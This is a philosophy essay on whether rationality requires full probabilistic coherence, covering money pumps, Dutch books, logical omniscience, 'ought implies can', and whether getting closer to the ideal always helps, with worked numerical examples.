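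Coherence is also a poor guide to accuracy when one compares different people. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig imagine two people. The first is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does, which is coherent. The second is 99.9% sure that it does and 1% sure that it does not, which is incoherent because the probabilities add up to 100.9%. Since HIV does cause AIDS, the first person's total squared error is 1.96 and the second's is about 0.0001. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a belief like the first person's, held in the South African government, caused some 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment.

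A defender can answer that the argument compares people only with better versions of themselves, and that the incoherent person would be even more accurate with credences of 0.9945 and 0.0055. That is true, but the change would reduce the error by only 0.00004, which hardly seems to justify an afternoon's work.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

The corresponding argument about preferences is the money pump. Suppose the trader prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. In the version Hedden uses, she starts with one pie of each kind. She pays 10 cents for each of three trades, exchanging the cherry pie for a second blueberry, then a blueberry for a second apple, then an apple for a cherry. She ends up with one pie of each kind again, but has lost 30 cents.

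In an older version, she starts with only a cherry pie and gets each offer only if she accepted the one before, so an agent that looks ahead can protect itself by turning down the first offer. In this version, she gets all three offers whether or not she accepts any of them, and she prefers to accept each one whatever she does about the others.

Hedden nevertheless denies that the lost 30 cents makes her preferences irrational. In Hedden's view, an agent can be rationally required at a given time only to make decisions it can make at that time. If the trader believes that nothing she decides now will affect the later trades, each trade is the right decision when she makes it. The series as a whole is bad for her, but she never gets to decide on the series. Hedden compares her to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. When both defect, nobody concludes that the pair is irrational. But if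 she believes she would stick to a decision to refuse all three trades, she makes an ordinary mistake by not deciding to refuse them.

The way philosophers treat similar cases gives this some support. Eve's preferences about Satan's apple also lead her step by step to a bad result she could foresee, and few people think she should stop liking apple. So a bad result over time can't be enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational. Hedden still suspects that circular preferences are irrational, but for another reason. If someone has more reason to want apple pie than blueberry, and blueberry than cherry, she can't also have more reason to want cherry than apple. At least one of her circular preferences must therefore lack support, and she can know that without trading any pies.

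This objection doesn't help the trader with her two tickets, because she can buy both at once. But it removes a common reason for thinking an agent must be consistent from one day to the next.

The money pump is also the easiest of these traps for a limited agent to escape. The trader needs no theory of preference to notice that she has the same pies as before and less money. If she waits until then to stop trading, she loses 30 cents, whereas reviewing all her preferences might take weeks.

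### The digit of π

Savage's bettor, who has to bet on a remote digit of π, is in a much worse position than the trader. Suppose she wins 10 for naming the digit correctly. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so it is worth 1. Computing the digit would guarantee her the 10, so she should do it only if it costs less than 9.

This reasoning is sensible, but she can't carry it out within the standard theory, because the theory describes an agent that has already done all its thinking. A fully coherent agent already has a credence of 1 in the correct digit, so computing it would tell that agent nothing and be worth 0.

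The arguments for coherence are also weaker in the bettor's case. Someone who has worked out that the digit is 7 can sell her a ticket on 3 for 0.10, and she is certain to lose. But the seller knows something she doesn't, whereas the trader's bookmaker knew no more about the weather than the trader did. The accuracy argument has a similar gap. Ten credences of 0.1 have a squared error of 0.90, and a credence of 1 in the right digit has none. The trader needed only a little arithmetic to find her better credences, but the bettor would have to do the computation that she has good reason to avoid.

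The statistician I. J. Good suggested a way around the difficulty. The bettor imagines an accomplice who knows the digit but hasn't told her. She can be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows, though not about the digit itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this changes the subject from a fact of mathematics to a guessing game.

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed changing the theory itself. The standard probability laws apply to everything logically possible. Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible for a particular person, meaning whatever she doesn't know to be false. He also denied that people automatically know what follows from what they know. Someone can know one thing, and know that a second follows from it, but never draw the conclusion.

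This theory allows the bettor to have a credence of 0.1 in each digit. If she then calculates that the digit is 7, she rules out the other nine, much as she would after an observation. She can now learn something from the calculation, so it makes sense to say that it is worth 9 to her. The theory doesn't make the same allowance for the trader, because she knows that it will either rain or not.

Hacking's change makes the standard more realistic while still requiring coherence. But it demands the least from people who work out the least. If the bettor could find the digit in two seconds and doesn't bother, her credences of 0.1 still meet the standard, and she can be criticized only for laziness. Logical induction, a later method, adds requirements for how such credences should improve as the agent computes more.

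### Do incoherent people lose money?

How hard an agent should try to be coherent depends partly on how much incoherence harms it in practice, which psychologists have rarely measured. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature and found 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, but no case in them of anyone repeatedly losing money through circular choices.

They also found 1,036 articles from a search on preference reversals. In a typical reversal, a person picks lottery A over lottery B but asks $3 for A and $5 for B. Someone could sell her B for $5, give her A in exchange for it, and then buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. Only four of the studies tested whether people who reverse their preferences lose money in this way. In one, the rate of reversals began at 33%, fell by half after three rounds of such trading and was below 5% after nine. In another, a group went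 from 55 reversals to one after three trades. A third study found no fall in the number of reversals, but each one cost people 39% less.

Arkes and colleagues then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies contained ten studies, and only one seemed worth a closer look. Its participants had placed bets that broke the law of probability that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. The money was imaginary, though Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found a similar result with real payoffs.

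This is less evidence of harm than one would expect, given how often psychologists treat incoherence as harmful. But Arkes and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that incoherence is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test for, or they may have tested for it, found none and been unable to publish.

There is a little direct evidence that more coherent beliefs are not always more accurate. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another and how well they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The men's beliefs also did not explain whether they reported taking the test.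 This is one small study of one question, and if the men's beliefs did not affect their decisions about the test, incoherence could not have made those decisions worse.

Defenders of coherence can reply that there may be few people to exploit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the supposed evidence for circular preferences combines choices made at different times, and people are allowed to change their minds. The trading experiments can also count in favour of coherence, because most participants stopped reversing their preferences once it cost them money, which suggests that they saw the reversals as mistakes. But they didn't need to be coherent beforehand, since waiting to fix the problem until they lost something is reasonable when the losses are small and easy to notice.

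Another answer is that a heuristic the critics favour itself depends on coherence. Arkes and colleagues want to judge ways of thinking by how well they succeed in a given environment instead of by coherence. The heuristic, take-the-best, guesses which of two cities is larger from the most reliable clue that distinguishes them. According to the encyclopedia, nobody could use this rule without first ranking the clues consistently by reliability. A circular ranking would have no most reliable clue to start from.

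Arkes and colleagues can accept that, since they object only to coherence as a universal test. They mention a species of fish in which males watch their rivals fight. If one rival beats a second and the second beats a third, the watching male infers that the first would beat the third, and so avoids fights that he would lose. The inference is worth making because it prevents injuries, whereas a person gains nothing comparable from making their preferences among pies consistent.

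### A couple with one wallet

Hanson (2001), in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, observes that outsiders can exploit groups in the same way, and that hardly anyone minds. Suppose a husband has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and his wife has the reverse. A bookmaker sells him a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and sells her a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't, each for 0.60. Each spouse's credences are coherent, but together they have paid 1.20 for a return of 1.

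They could have avoided this by betting against each other, or by talking until they agreed. Larger groups often find that too much trouble, and economists call the outsider who then profits from their differences a middleman. Hanson notes that economists usually welcome middlemen and that towns compete to attract them. By trading with everyone, middlemen make the group behave more like a single rational agent. If exploitation is harmless or even useful for groups, Hanson argues, avoiding it can't be the main reason for individuals to be rational. Reconciling the parts of one mind may also take a lot of effort. Hanson suspects that people prize consistency in individuals because it is a sign of mental ability.

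The comparison works better against the argument that coherence protects people from bookmakers than against the view that the trader's fault lies in her values. Neither the husband nor the wife puts two prices on the same thing. The trader can tell from her own credences that she will lose, but neither spouse can tell from theirs that the couple will. Still, if the couple share their money, most people would say that they should have talked before spending 1.20, provided that talking was less trouble than losing 0.20. The same advice is sensible for one person with two conflicting opinions.

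### A misprint or a blunder?

A misprint is a defect in a book even if finding it would have taken the publisher another month, but it doesn't show that the proofreader was careless. Similarly, the arguments from inconsistent values and from accuracy support the conclusion that the trader's credences are defective, however much thinking it would take to correct them. They don't show that the trader reasoned carelessly.

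Calling the trader irrational requires a further premise about what she should have done. That premise is easy to supply for the 0.6 and 0.6, because if she is about to buy both tickets, she has both numbers in mind and only has to add them. There is no such premise for the digit of π, since she would lose more by computing it than by not computing it.

Most incoherence lies in between. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who has 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. Comparing every pair of these 3,000 beliefs takes 4,498,500 checks. At one second each, the checks would take about 156 eight-hour days. Arkes and colleagues put it at more than six years, which is too high. The checks would still miss contradictions that appear only among three or more beliefs taken together. The effort doesn't always improve one's beliefs either. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues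 that limited agents often have to give up some accuracy to be more coherent.

So a limited agent has good reason to repair an incoherence that it has noticed, can fix with little effort and is about to act on. The arguments give it no general reason to look for others. A defender of the ideal can still say that undiscovered incoherence makes the agent less than fully rational, but must then explain how rationality can require something that the agent would be foolish or unable to do.

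## Can rationality require what an agent cannot do?

The simplest argument against the ideal leaves aside the cost of thinking and relies only on what people are able to do. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, sets out a version of it in order to reject it. Applied to coherence, it goes like this:

1. If rationality requires full coherence, people ought to be fully coherent.
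2. People can do whatever they ought to do.
3. Nobody can be fully coherent.
4. Therefore, rationality does not require full coherence.

The third premise is the safest. A truth table has one line for each way of marking a set of claims true or false, and beliefs built from those claims are consistent if they all come out true on at least one line. Each extra claim doubles the number of lines. At one line a second, checking a table for ten independent claims takes 17 minutes, one for 20 takes 12 days, and one for 30 takes 34 years. Cherniak's 140 beliefs need about 1.4 × 10⁴² lines, and most people have far more than 140 beliefs.

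Writing out the whole table is often not the quickest way to find a contradiction. But full coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth, and there are infinitely many, with no limit on their complexity. Logicians have proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence of standard logic, whether it is a logical truth, so even an enormous computer would fall short of full coherence.

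Cherniak proposed a much weaker standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required only that an agent sometimes remove some of the contradictions that arise among its beliefs. An agent could meet this standard by occasionally removing a few contradictions, so Cherniak added a theory of feasible inferences, which sets a higher standard when human memory makes the relevant information easy to recall. The market trader, who has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, would then have no excuse if she had both numbers in mind when she bought her tickets.

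### What does "can" mean?

Philosophers call the second premise "ought implies can". It is hard to deny for a task like lifting a boulder, but whether it holds for believing something depends heavily on which sense of "can" is meant. In *Reasons and Abilities*, Gardner distinguishes what a person can do as things stand, what they could do if their will were not weak, and what is humanly possible even if they personally could never do it. A child who has not studied geometry can't prove Pythagoras's theorem in the first sense but can in the third, because a proof is humanly possible.

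Full coherence is impossible in all three senses, so the argument needs only a modest version of the principle, on which no one is required to do what no human being could do.

Smithies's counterexamples are about individuals. A patient with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and cannot believe otherwise. Most people would still call the belief irrational. The encyclopedia gives a less extreme case, based on an argument by the philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee. A mother has evidence that supports her son's guilt but finds it too disturbing to assess. It seems she ought to believe he is guilty, even though she can't.

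These cases refute the principle if "can" means what this person is able to do now. They don't refute the modest version, because other people can believe what the patient and the mother cannot. Smithies asks why a requirement that can apply to one person who is unable to meet it couldn't also apply to human beings in general. This is a fair challenge, but critics can answer that a standard nobody meets won't distinguish the patient from the doctor, since both are incoherent. To meet this objection, defenders of the ideal need a way to rank people who all fall short of it.

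### Grading without commanding

The usual defence is that we can judge people by a standard without requiring them to meet it. No human plays perfect chess, but we can still compare real games with perfect play. David Christensen, quoted by Smithies, writes that in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, "we need not grade on effort".

Smithies distinguishes two senses of "ought". In the thick sense, we can fairly blame people for not doing what they ought to do, so what they ought to do depends on what they can do. In the thin sense, what people ought to do is just what some standard requires. In Feldman's examples, chefs ought to make delicious food and jugglers ought to keep the balls in the air, whether or not they can. Smithies concludes that the argument's two premises are not both true in any single sense. The first is false in the thick sense, because the ideal may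 require coherence of people whom nobody should blame for lacking it, and the second is false in the thin sense.

The two senses can support opposite choices. Christensen imagines that he has proved a fairly complex theorem of logic, checked the proof several times, and must decide whether to bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $200,000, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of a mistake is less than one in four million, and nobody checks proofs that reliably. An ideal agent would be certain of the theorem and take the bet, but by ordinary standards Christensen should refuse it.

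Smithies accepts both verdicts, and thinks the question of which one to follow has no answer until we decide whether to take human limits into account. But a person offered the bet must either take it or decline it, and hardly anyone would advise them to take it. So the argument against the ideal succeeds for the "ought" that people use when deciding what to do, and the defence preserves the ideal only as a standard for evaluation.

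Patients with Capgras delusion believe that someone close to them has been replaced by an impostor. People call this belief irrational without first asking whether the patient could give it up, which is a problem for the view that bounded rationality is the only kind.

In *Belief First* (2016), Huber accepts that "ought" implies "can" but draws the opposite conclusion from Cherniak's. Huber argues that if the principle holds, epistemology is about what ideal agents should believe, where ideal agents have no computational limits and always believe every logical truth. This keeps both the principle and the ideal. But if the requirements apply only to agents who can meet them, they don't apply to the trader, and we need another explanation of what is wrong with her credences.

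### Why doesn't the ideal require knowing everything?

If a standard of rationality can ignore human limits, it is not obvious how much it should demand. The philosopher Richard Foley objected that knowing all the facts is as much an ideal as knowing all of logic. Nobody thinks a person is less rational for not knowing how many fish are in the sea, so why should not knowing an obscure theorem be a failure of rationality?

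Christensen answers by comparing two hikers. Kelly sees a grizzly bear cub close by and knows that being near one is dangerous, but she doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that being near a grizzly cub is dangerous, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that an agent who never made a mistake like Kelly's would be logically omniscient, but such an agent could still lack factual information, as Cherry does.

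Smithies adds a comparison with a demon that deceives people. Someone could still be perfectly rational if the demon filled her senses with illusions, even though she would have many false beliefs, but not if it made contradictions seem true to her.

Carr (2022) argues in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that a requirement to know everything doesn't make sense. Suppose it is going to rain and someone is unsure whether it will. If she ought to believe every actual truth, she ought to believe both that it will rain and that she is unsure whether it will. But once she believes that it will rain, she is no longer unsure, so the other belief is false.

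Bad reasoning clearly differs from missing information, but it is less clear that all ignorance of logic counts as bad reasoning. Kelly missed a step that anyone could take. A mathematician who spends a lifetime failing to find a proof has missed no such step, and critics of the ideal object to treating the two cases alike. Smithies admits that the intuitions about the demon are "not irresistible".

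### One ranking, different circumstances

Carr thinks the two sides share more than they realise. On a standard account in linguistics, what someone ought to do depends on which circumstances we hold fixed and how we rank the possibilities they leave open. The person ought to do whatever ranks best.

For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay a fine. These statements are consistent and rely on the same library rules, but the second takes it as given that Kerry will be late. In the same way, Carr says, people ought never to forget their evidence, but if they do forget some, they ought to have credences that fit what they remember. Ideal rationality is then the special case in which we hold no mental limits fixed.

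A theory of rationality could include rules for people who have already broken its first rule, which would help with the worry that the ideal is pointless because everyone falls short of it. Library rules work this way. They require people with overdue books to pay a fine, and they require anyone who doesn't pay it to answer calls from the collections agency.

But someone has to supply those further rules. Carr denies that they follow from the ideal, and thinks a state closer to the ideal can sometimes rank lower than one further away. Julia Staffel and others do rank people's credences by their distance from the ideal, but this raises its own problems.

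Reconciling the two standards through context also faces a linguistic objection. "Rational" is commonly compared with "tall". A child can be tall for a toddler and short for a basketball player, so perhaps a person can be rational for a human being and irrational for an ideal agent. Siscoe argues in *Real and Ideal Rationality* that no version of this idea fits our everyday judgments about rationality. In *Rational Supererogation and Epistemic Permissivism*, he classifies "rational" as an absolute adjective, unlike "tall".

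"Straight" is a typical absolute adjective. If there are two short glasses on a table and someone asks for the tall one, people hand over the taller. If there are two bent sticks and someone asks for the straight one, the natural reply is that neither is straight, even if one is less bent. Suppose one person is 70% sure that 12 + 7 = 19 and another is 50% sure. The first person's credence is more rational, but it would be odd to call it rational.

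If "rational" works like "straight", then strictly speaking nobody is rational. People may call each other rational only loosely, as they call a road with slight bends straight, without any change of standard. This explanation makes Carr's account less convincing as a description of the word "rational". It doesn't affect her point about Kerry, and we can't tell from the grammar of an adjective whether it is more useful to measure people against an ideal agent or against the best they could have done.

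### Is only the ideal free of convention?

Carr studies the ideal mainly because she thinks every other standard is partly arbitrary. She calls an evaluation "normatively robust" if it doesn't depend on convention or on a choice of context that could just as well have been different. A convention, such as driving on the left, is a regularity that helps people coordinate when another would have worked equally well.

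Carr's best example uses a theorem that the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved, which says that every natural number is the sum of four squares. For instance, 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. Carr imagines a Lagrange who infers this directly from Peano's axioms, with no steps in between. The inference is valid, so it can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Yet most people would call it a lucky guess and say that he isn't justified in believing the theorem.

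Carr's explanation draws on work by the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. People evaluate each other's reasoning so that they can rely on what others tell them. To do this, a community needs a fairly short list of rules that its members can follow and check. Many lists would work, so which one a community adopts is a matter of convention. Any such list will exclude some good inferences. Agents without limits would need no list, because they could accept every valid rule.

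Thorstad replies that defenders of bounded rationality don't have to accept this account of what evaluations are for. They could judge people by how accurate their beliefs are, or by how much good their thinking does, compared with what they could achieve given their limits, and neither standard depends on convention. On such a view, if Lagrange could reliably make the leap, it would be rational for him to make it, even though his neighbours couldn't check it.

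The ideal may not be entirely free of convention either. In another of Carr's examples, one person has to see 23 quokkas (small Australian marsupials) with black noses, and none without, before being 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses, while another needs to see only 19. Both can be perfectly coherent. If their rules are equally good at leading to the truth, having more memory or thinking faster won't help them work out which is right. Carr isn't convinced that such ties exist, but she allows that if they do, some theories that philosophers usually regard as ideal may be partly conventional. Only coherence would then be sure to be free of convention, and coherence alone leaves open how confident to be about almost anything.

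Daoust (2026), in *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals*, disputes Carr's argument on its own terms. Daoust first objects that ideal theory can't establish robust norms by itself, because one must also confirm that its central results hold in other contexts. For example, an ideal agent should take account of all its evidence, but this stops being good policy once examining evidence takes time and some of it hardly matters. Daoust uses "robust" in a slightly different sense from Carr, who tested whether a norm depends on convention or an arbitrary context, not whether it also holds for other agents.

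Daoust's second claim is that only frameworks from non-ideal epistemology can capture the fundamental nature of norms for belief. Carr's account offers some support for this. If ideal rationality is the special case with no limits held fixed, then a theory that covers every set of limits also covers ideal rationality. Carr agrees that the reverse doesn't hold when she denies that the lower part of the ranking follows from the top.

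### Which limits count?

Defenders of bounded rationality still have to say which limits they hold fixed. If they hold every limit fixed, everyone counts as rational, because everyone does the only thing they could have done with the habits, moods and prejudices they had at the time.

Carr lists some limits that people ordinarily accept as excuses, such as limited memory, computing power and processing speed. She also lists some that they don't accept, including implicit bias, unreliable heuristics, delusional reasoning, and overestimating one's driving ability or how far one is in the right in a quarrel with one's spouse. What distinguishes the limits that excuse from those that don't?

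We can't distinguish limits on memory and logic from biases by saying that everyone has those limits, because many biases are just as widespread. And if someone with the fictional Lagrange's powers existed, that wouldn't make the rest of us irrational. We also can't say that people can improve only on their biases, since they can improve their memories with mnemonics and their logic with practice. Carr concludes that the line is blurry and could always be drawn somewhere else.

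Thorstad proposes holding fixed an agent's cognitive architecture and nothing else about its mind, because agents cannot change their architecture at the moment of choice but can choose how to think within it. He also points out that cognitive scientists already use this distinction, so it is not ad hoc. The table compares his proposal with Carr's lists.

| Limit | Does it ordinarily excuse people? | Is it part of the architecture? |
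|---|---|---|
| Capacity of working memory | Yes | Yes |
| Speed of thought | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to retain information | Yes | Capacity is, but forgetting a particular fact is not |
| Use of an unreliable heuristic | No | No |
| Inflated opinion of one's driving | No | No |
| Implicit bias | No | Probably not |

The match is good, though Thorstad doesn't claim that the line is perfectly sharp. He compares it to the line between culpable and innocent ignorance, which philosophers accept even though they disagree about where it lies. He is also cautious about implicit bias, because researchers disagree about what it is and some think it can be blameworthy without being irrational.

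Forgetting is a harder case. Thorstad's example is someone who forgets their partner's birthday. Memory's limited capacity is part of the architecture, but losing this particular fact is not, so if we can judge people's memories at all, the forgetful partner has no excuse. But a memory with a fixed capacity has to lose something, and it would be strange to excuse people for forgetting in general and then blame them for each thing they forget. A better test would be whether they kept what was most worth keeping, which depends on how they use their memory as a whole.

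Brain damage is a harder case. Carr discusses somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one of one's own limbs belongs to someone else. Thorstad treats delusional reasoning as a bad choice of strategy, since our architecture allows us to reason in other ways. That may not be true of someone with a brain lesion, and Thorstad holds fixed the architecture of the particular agent, not of human beings in general. If the lesion is part of the patient's architecture, the delusion may count as the best the patient can do, and so not as irrational. If it isn't, Thorstad needs a reason to make allowances for a small working memory but not for a damaged brain. The case can't be set aside as borderline, because it is central to what people mean by "irrational".

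Thorstad's reason for holding architecture fixed also applies to things outside the architecture, such as emotions. Smithies borrows the philosopher Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. The most reasonable thing would be to shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit the man with his racket if he stayed, so he should leave the court at once. He can't get rid of his anger at the moment of choice, even though it isn't part of his cognitive architecture, and advice that ignored it would be dangerous.

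One answer is that the limits we should hold fixed depend on the question we are asking. We hold the player's anger fixed when deciding what he should do next, but not when deciding whether he is a reasonable person. Carr notes that people already talk this way, for example when they call a belief rational given someone's inflated estimate of their own driving. But accepting this answer means conceding much of her argument, since no single list of limits would then be right for every purpose. Still, the arbitrariness may be less serious than she thinks, because the purpose can determine which limits to hold fixed.

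Thorstad's proposal also makes allowances for individuals that ordinary judgments of belief don't make. Carr finds it puzzling that we ignore differences in what people are able to do when we judge their beliefs but consider them in morality, where a billionaire ought to give away far more than anyone else could. On Thorstad's view, two people might jump to the same conclusion from the same evidence, and only the quicker thinker would be irrational, because checking would have been easy for her. This seems acceptable, since we also expect more of a strong swimmer when someone is drowning. A developer can change an artificial agent's architecture, which raises further questions about what to hold fixed when judging what the agent can do.

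Even when an agent's limits are settled, a bounded standard can be too demanding. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* includes an objection by the philosopher Z Quanbeck. Thorstad judges inquiry by its consequences, and Quanbeck thinks this standard is so demanding that it undermines Thorstad's hope of showing that many apparent biases are rational for people with limited minds. An agent may also be able to follow the best procedure open to it but have no way of discovering which one that is. If "ought" implies "can", it matters whether the agent could have found the procedure as well as whether it could have followed it.

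### The best that human beings can attain

A third possibility is to hold fixed the limits of the human species. In *Epistemology Idealized*, Pasnau (2013) accepts that "ought" implies "can". He recommends starting from the best state of knowledge that humans, rather than a god, could reach in a world like ours, and then asking how much of this ideal it is reasonable to apply to ordinary people in everyday life.

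Pasnau finds this approach in Aristotle and Descartes. Descartes's ideal was *scientia*, a body of knowledge built up from certain foundations. He set it as a goal for a few inquirers and didn't require it of anyone else. He thought that hardly anyone had ever achieved it about anything, but he didn't conclude that people should give up their beliefs. He wrote that no sane person had ever seriously doubted that there is a world or that people have bodies. He published the *Meditations* in Latin instead of French so that weaker minds wouldn't think they too ought to follow his method.

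What human beings can achieve also affects what we should expect of ordinary believers. If it were possible to prove that the senses are reliable without relying on them, we might expect people to have some such support for trusting their senses. If nobody could do this, trusting the senses without it would have to be good enough, since otherwise people could hardly believe anything.

Pasnau suggests that Bayesian theories, too, describe an ideal that ordinary people can't put into practice. But he defines an ideal as the best that human beings can attain, and no human being can attain the full coherence that Bayesian theories require. The encyclopedia also raises the possibility that there is no best possible human reasoner, only better and better ones, just as there may be no fastest possible marathon runner.

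Thorstad has a different objection. Suppose someone wants to know what kind of tree is in the distance. The human ideal might be to search most of their memory for relevant information, since people can do that. When time is short or little depends on the answer, it may be more rational to go by the first similar tree that comes to mind, even though this is about as far from the ideal as possible. To explain why, we have to consider how much time and effort a longer search would take and how much it would improve the answer. Thorstad thinks we may as well apply a standard directly to a person's options, for example by asking which procedure would be most accurate for the effort.

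Pasnau could reply that we account for time and effort at the second step, when we decide how much of the ideal to apply. But then we would need a principle for weighing them against accuracy, and a description of the best human knower doesn't provide one.

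## Is an agent always better off closer to the ideal?

Many philosophers accept that nobody can be fully coherent but think people should come as close as they can. On this view, rationality comes in degrees and the ideal is a target. Julia Staffel develops the view in detail in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020).

An ideal that nobody can reach is worth pursuing only if getting closer to it brings some benefit. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Philosopher explores what it means to be imperfectly rational*, Staffel contrasts applying for a job with learning a language. The runner-up for a job gets no more than the candidate in sixth place, but someone who will never be fluent in a language still gains from every improvement. Staffel argues that coherence is like fluency in this respect, so becoming more coherent benefits people even if they never become fully coherent.

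### Measuring incoherence

The market trader has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Staffel's theory measures how far such credences are from the nearest coherent ones, and Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, lists four ways of doing this. The first adds up the changes the trader would have to make to become coherent. This puts her 0.2 away, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 as near as 0.5 and 0.5. The second plots each pair of credences as a point and takes the straight-line distance, which makes 0.5 and 0.5 the nearest coherent pair, about 0.14 away. The third counts only the largest single change. The fourth, from information theory, compares credences by their ratios instead of their differences.

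Another measure of incoherence is the loss a bookmaker can guarantee, divided by the money at stake. Without that division, the bookmaker could make anyone look more incoherent by selling bigger tickets. The trader loses 0.20 on two tickets that pay 1 each, or 10% of the stakes. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, concludes that one betting measure and a corresponding distance measure are particularly good at capturing a person's overall incoherence.

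### Two routes to coherence

Staffel and the computer scientist Glauber De Bona proved that, for a range of measures, moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences makes an agent more accurate whatever is true. One way of doing this also reduces the agent's guaranteed betting loss. The agent gains in both respects however small the move, even if it never reaches coherence.

The first three rows of the table show this route for the trader. The last two show another straight route that also ends in coherence. Error is again the squared distance from the truth.

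| Credence in rain, in no rain | Sure loss on two tickets | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.35, 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.985 | 0.185 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain are just as coherent as 0.5 and 0.5, and they protect the trader equally well from the bookmaker. But if it rains, her error is 1.62, about three times what it was when she was incoherent. The only coherent credences sure to reduce her error, whether or not it rains, are those between about 0.49 and 0.51 in rain. Greater coherence therefore doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, and advice to be more coherent is incomplete unless it also says how to change her credences.

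The guaranteed improvement may not be the best one either. Suppose a forecaster whom the trader has good reason to trust tells her that the chance of rain is 60%. She should then move to 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. She gives up the guarantee, but her expected error is 0.48, compared with 0.50 if she split the difference.

Savage's bettor can't work out how to become coherent without already knowing the digit of π. If she picked a digit at random and became certain of it, she would have a one in ten chance of being coherent, and her average error would double from 0.90 to 1.80.

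An agent may have the right credence without having reasoned well. Jackson discusses Staffel's example of two logic students who consider an unfamiliar logical truth. One gives it a credence of 0.5 and the other gives it 1. The second student is closer to the ideal, but many people would call the first more rational. Staffel suggests that 1 is the rational credence to have, but that the second student doesn't hold it rationally. Jackson replies that this assumes everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, including those they could never work out.

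### Safe from bookmakers but worse at choosing

Staffel treats a smaller sure loss as a practical benefit, since credences guide action. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, argues that the size of the sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. In Konek's example, a man knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but his credences are 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. He has to choose between two bets.

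| | Heads | Tails | Expected result at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Second bet | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

The second bet is better for anyone whose credence in heads is below 1/3, so the man chooses it if he relies on his credence in heads. But if he moves straight to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, he switches to the worse bet once his credence in heads passes 1/3. His credence in tails was too low to begin with, but it rises only to 0.5, and it would have to pass 2/3 to lead him to the better bet. His new credences protect him from the bookmaker, but 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails would protect him just as well, and he would choose the better bet.

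Konek wants to keep Staffel's theory but replace the betting measure. The replacement measures how far the choices that a credence recommends fall short of the best ones, on average, across the decisions the person may face. For credences in a claim and its negation, Konek proves that some route towards coherence is sure to reduce this average shortfall and improve accuracy, if the measures of the two are similar enough. The condition is needed because, for credences of 0.9 and 0.2, there are two standard measures for which no single step towards coherence guarantees both benefits. Konek doesn't fully defend the condition, so the claim that approximating coherence always brings both benefits still depends on it.

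### The theory of the second best

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1950s. A perfectly efficient economy meets a list of conditions, one of which is that the price of each good equals the cost of producing one more unit. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), the conventional wisdom was that governments should bring about these conditions wherever they could, even if other parts of the economy fell short. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when something prevents an economy from meeting one condition, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable.

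Suppose seven customers value a factory's product at 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Making each unit costs 3 and does 4 worth of damage to a river, and the government cannot make the factory pay for the damage. If the factory has a monopoly, it earns the most by charging 7, and four customers buy. Competition would bring the price down to 3, and all seven would buy.

| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
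| Value to customers, less production costs | 22 | 28 |
| Damage to the river | 16 | 28 |
| Net benefit | 6 | 0 |

If the river didn't matter, breaking up the monopoly would add 6. Because the river does matter, the breakup wipes out the whole benefit, even though it meets one more of the conditions for efficiency. Some economists doubt that such results help with real policy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* says the theory may be useful for blackboard demonstrations but doesn't help in analysing public issues. Still, the example refutes the rule that meeting more of an ideal's conditions is always an improvement.

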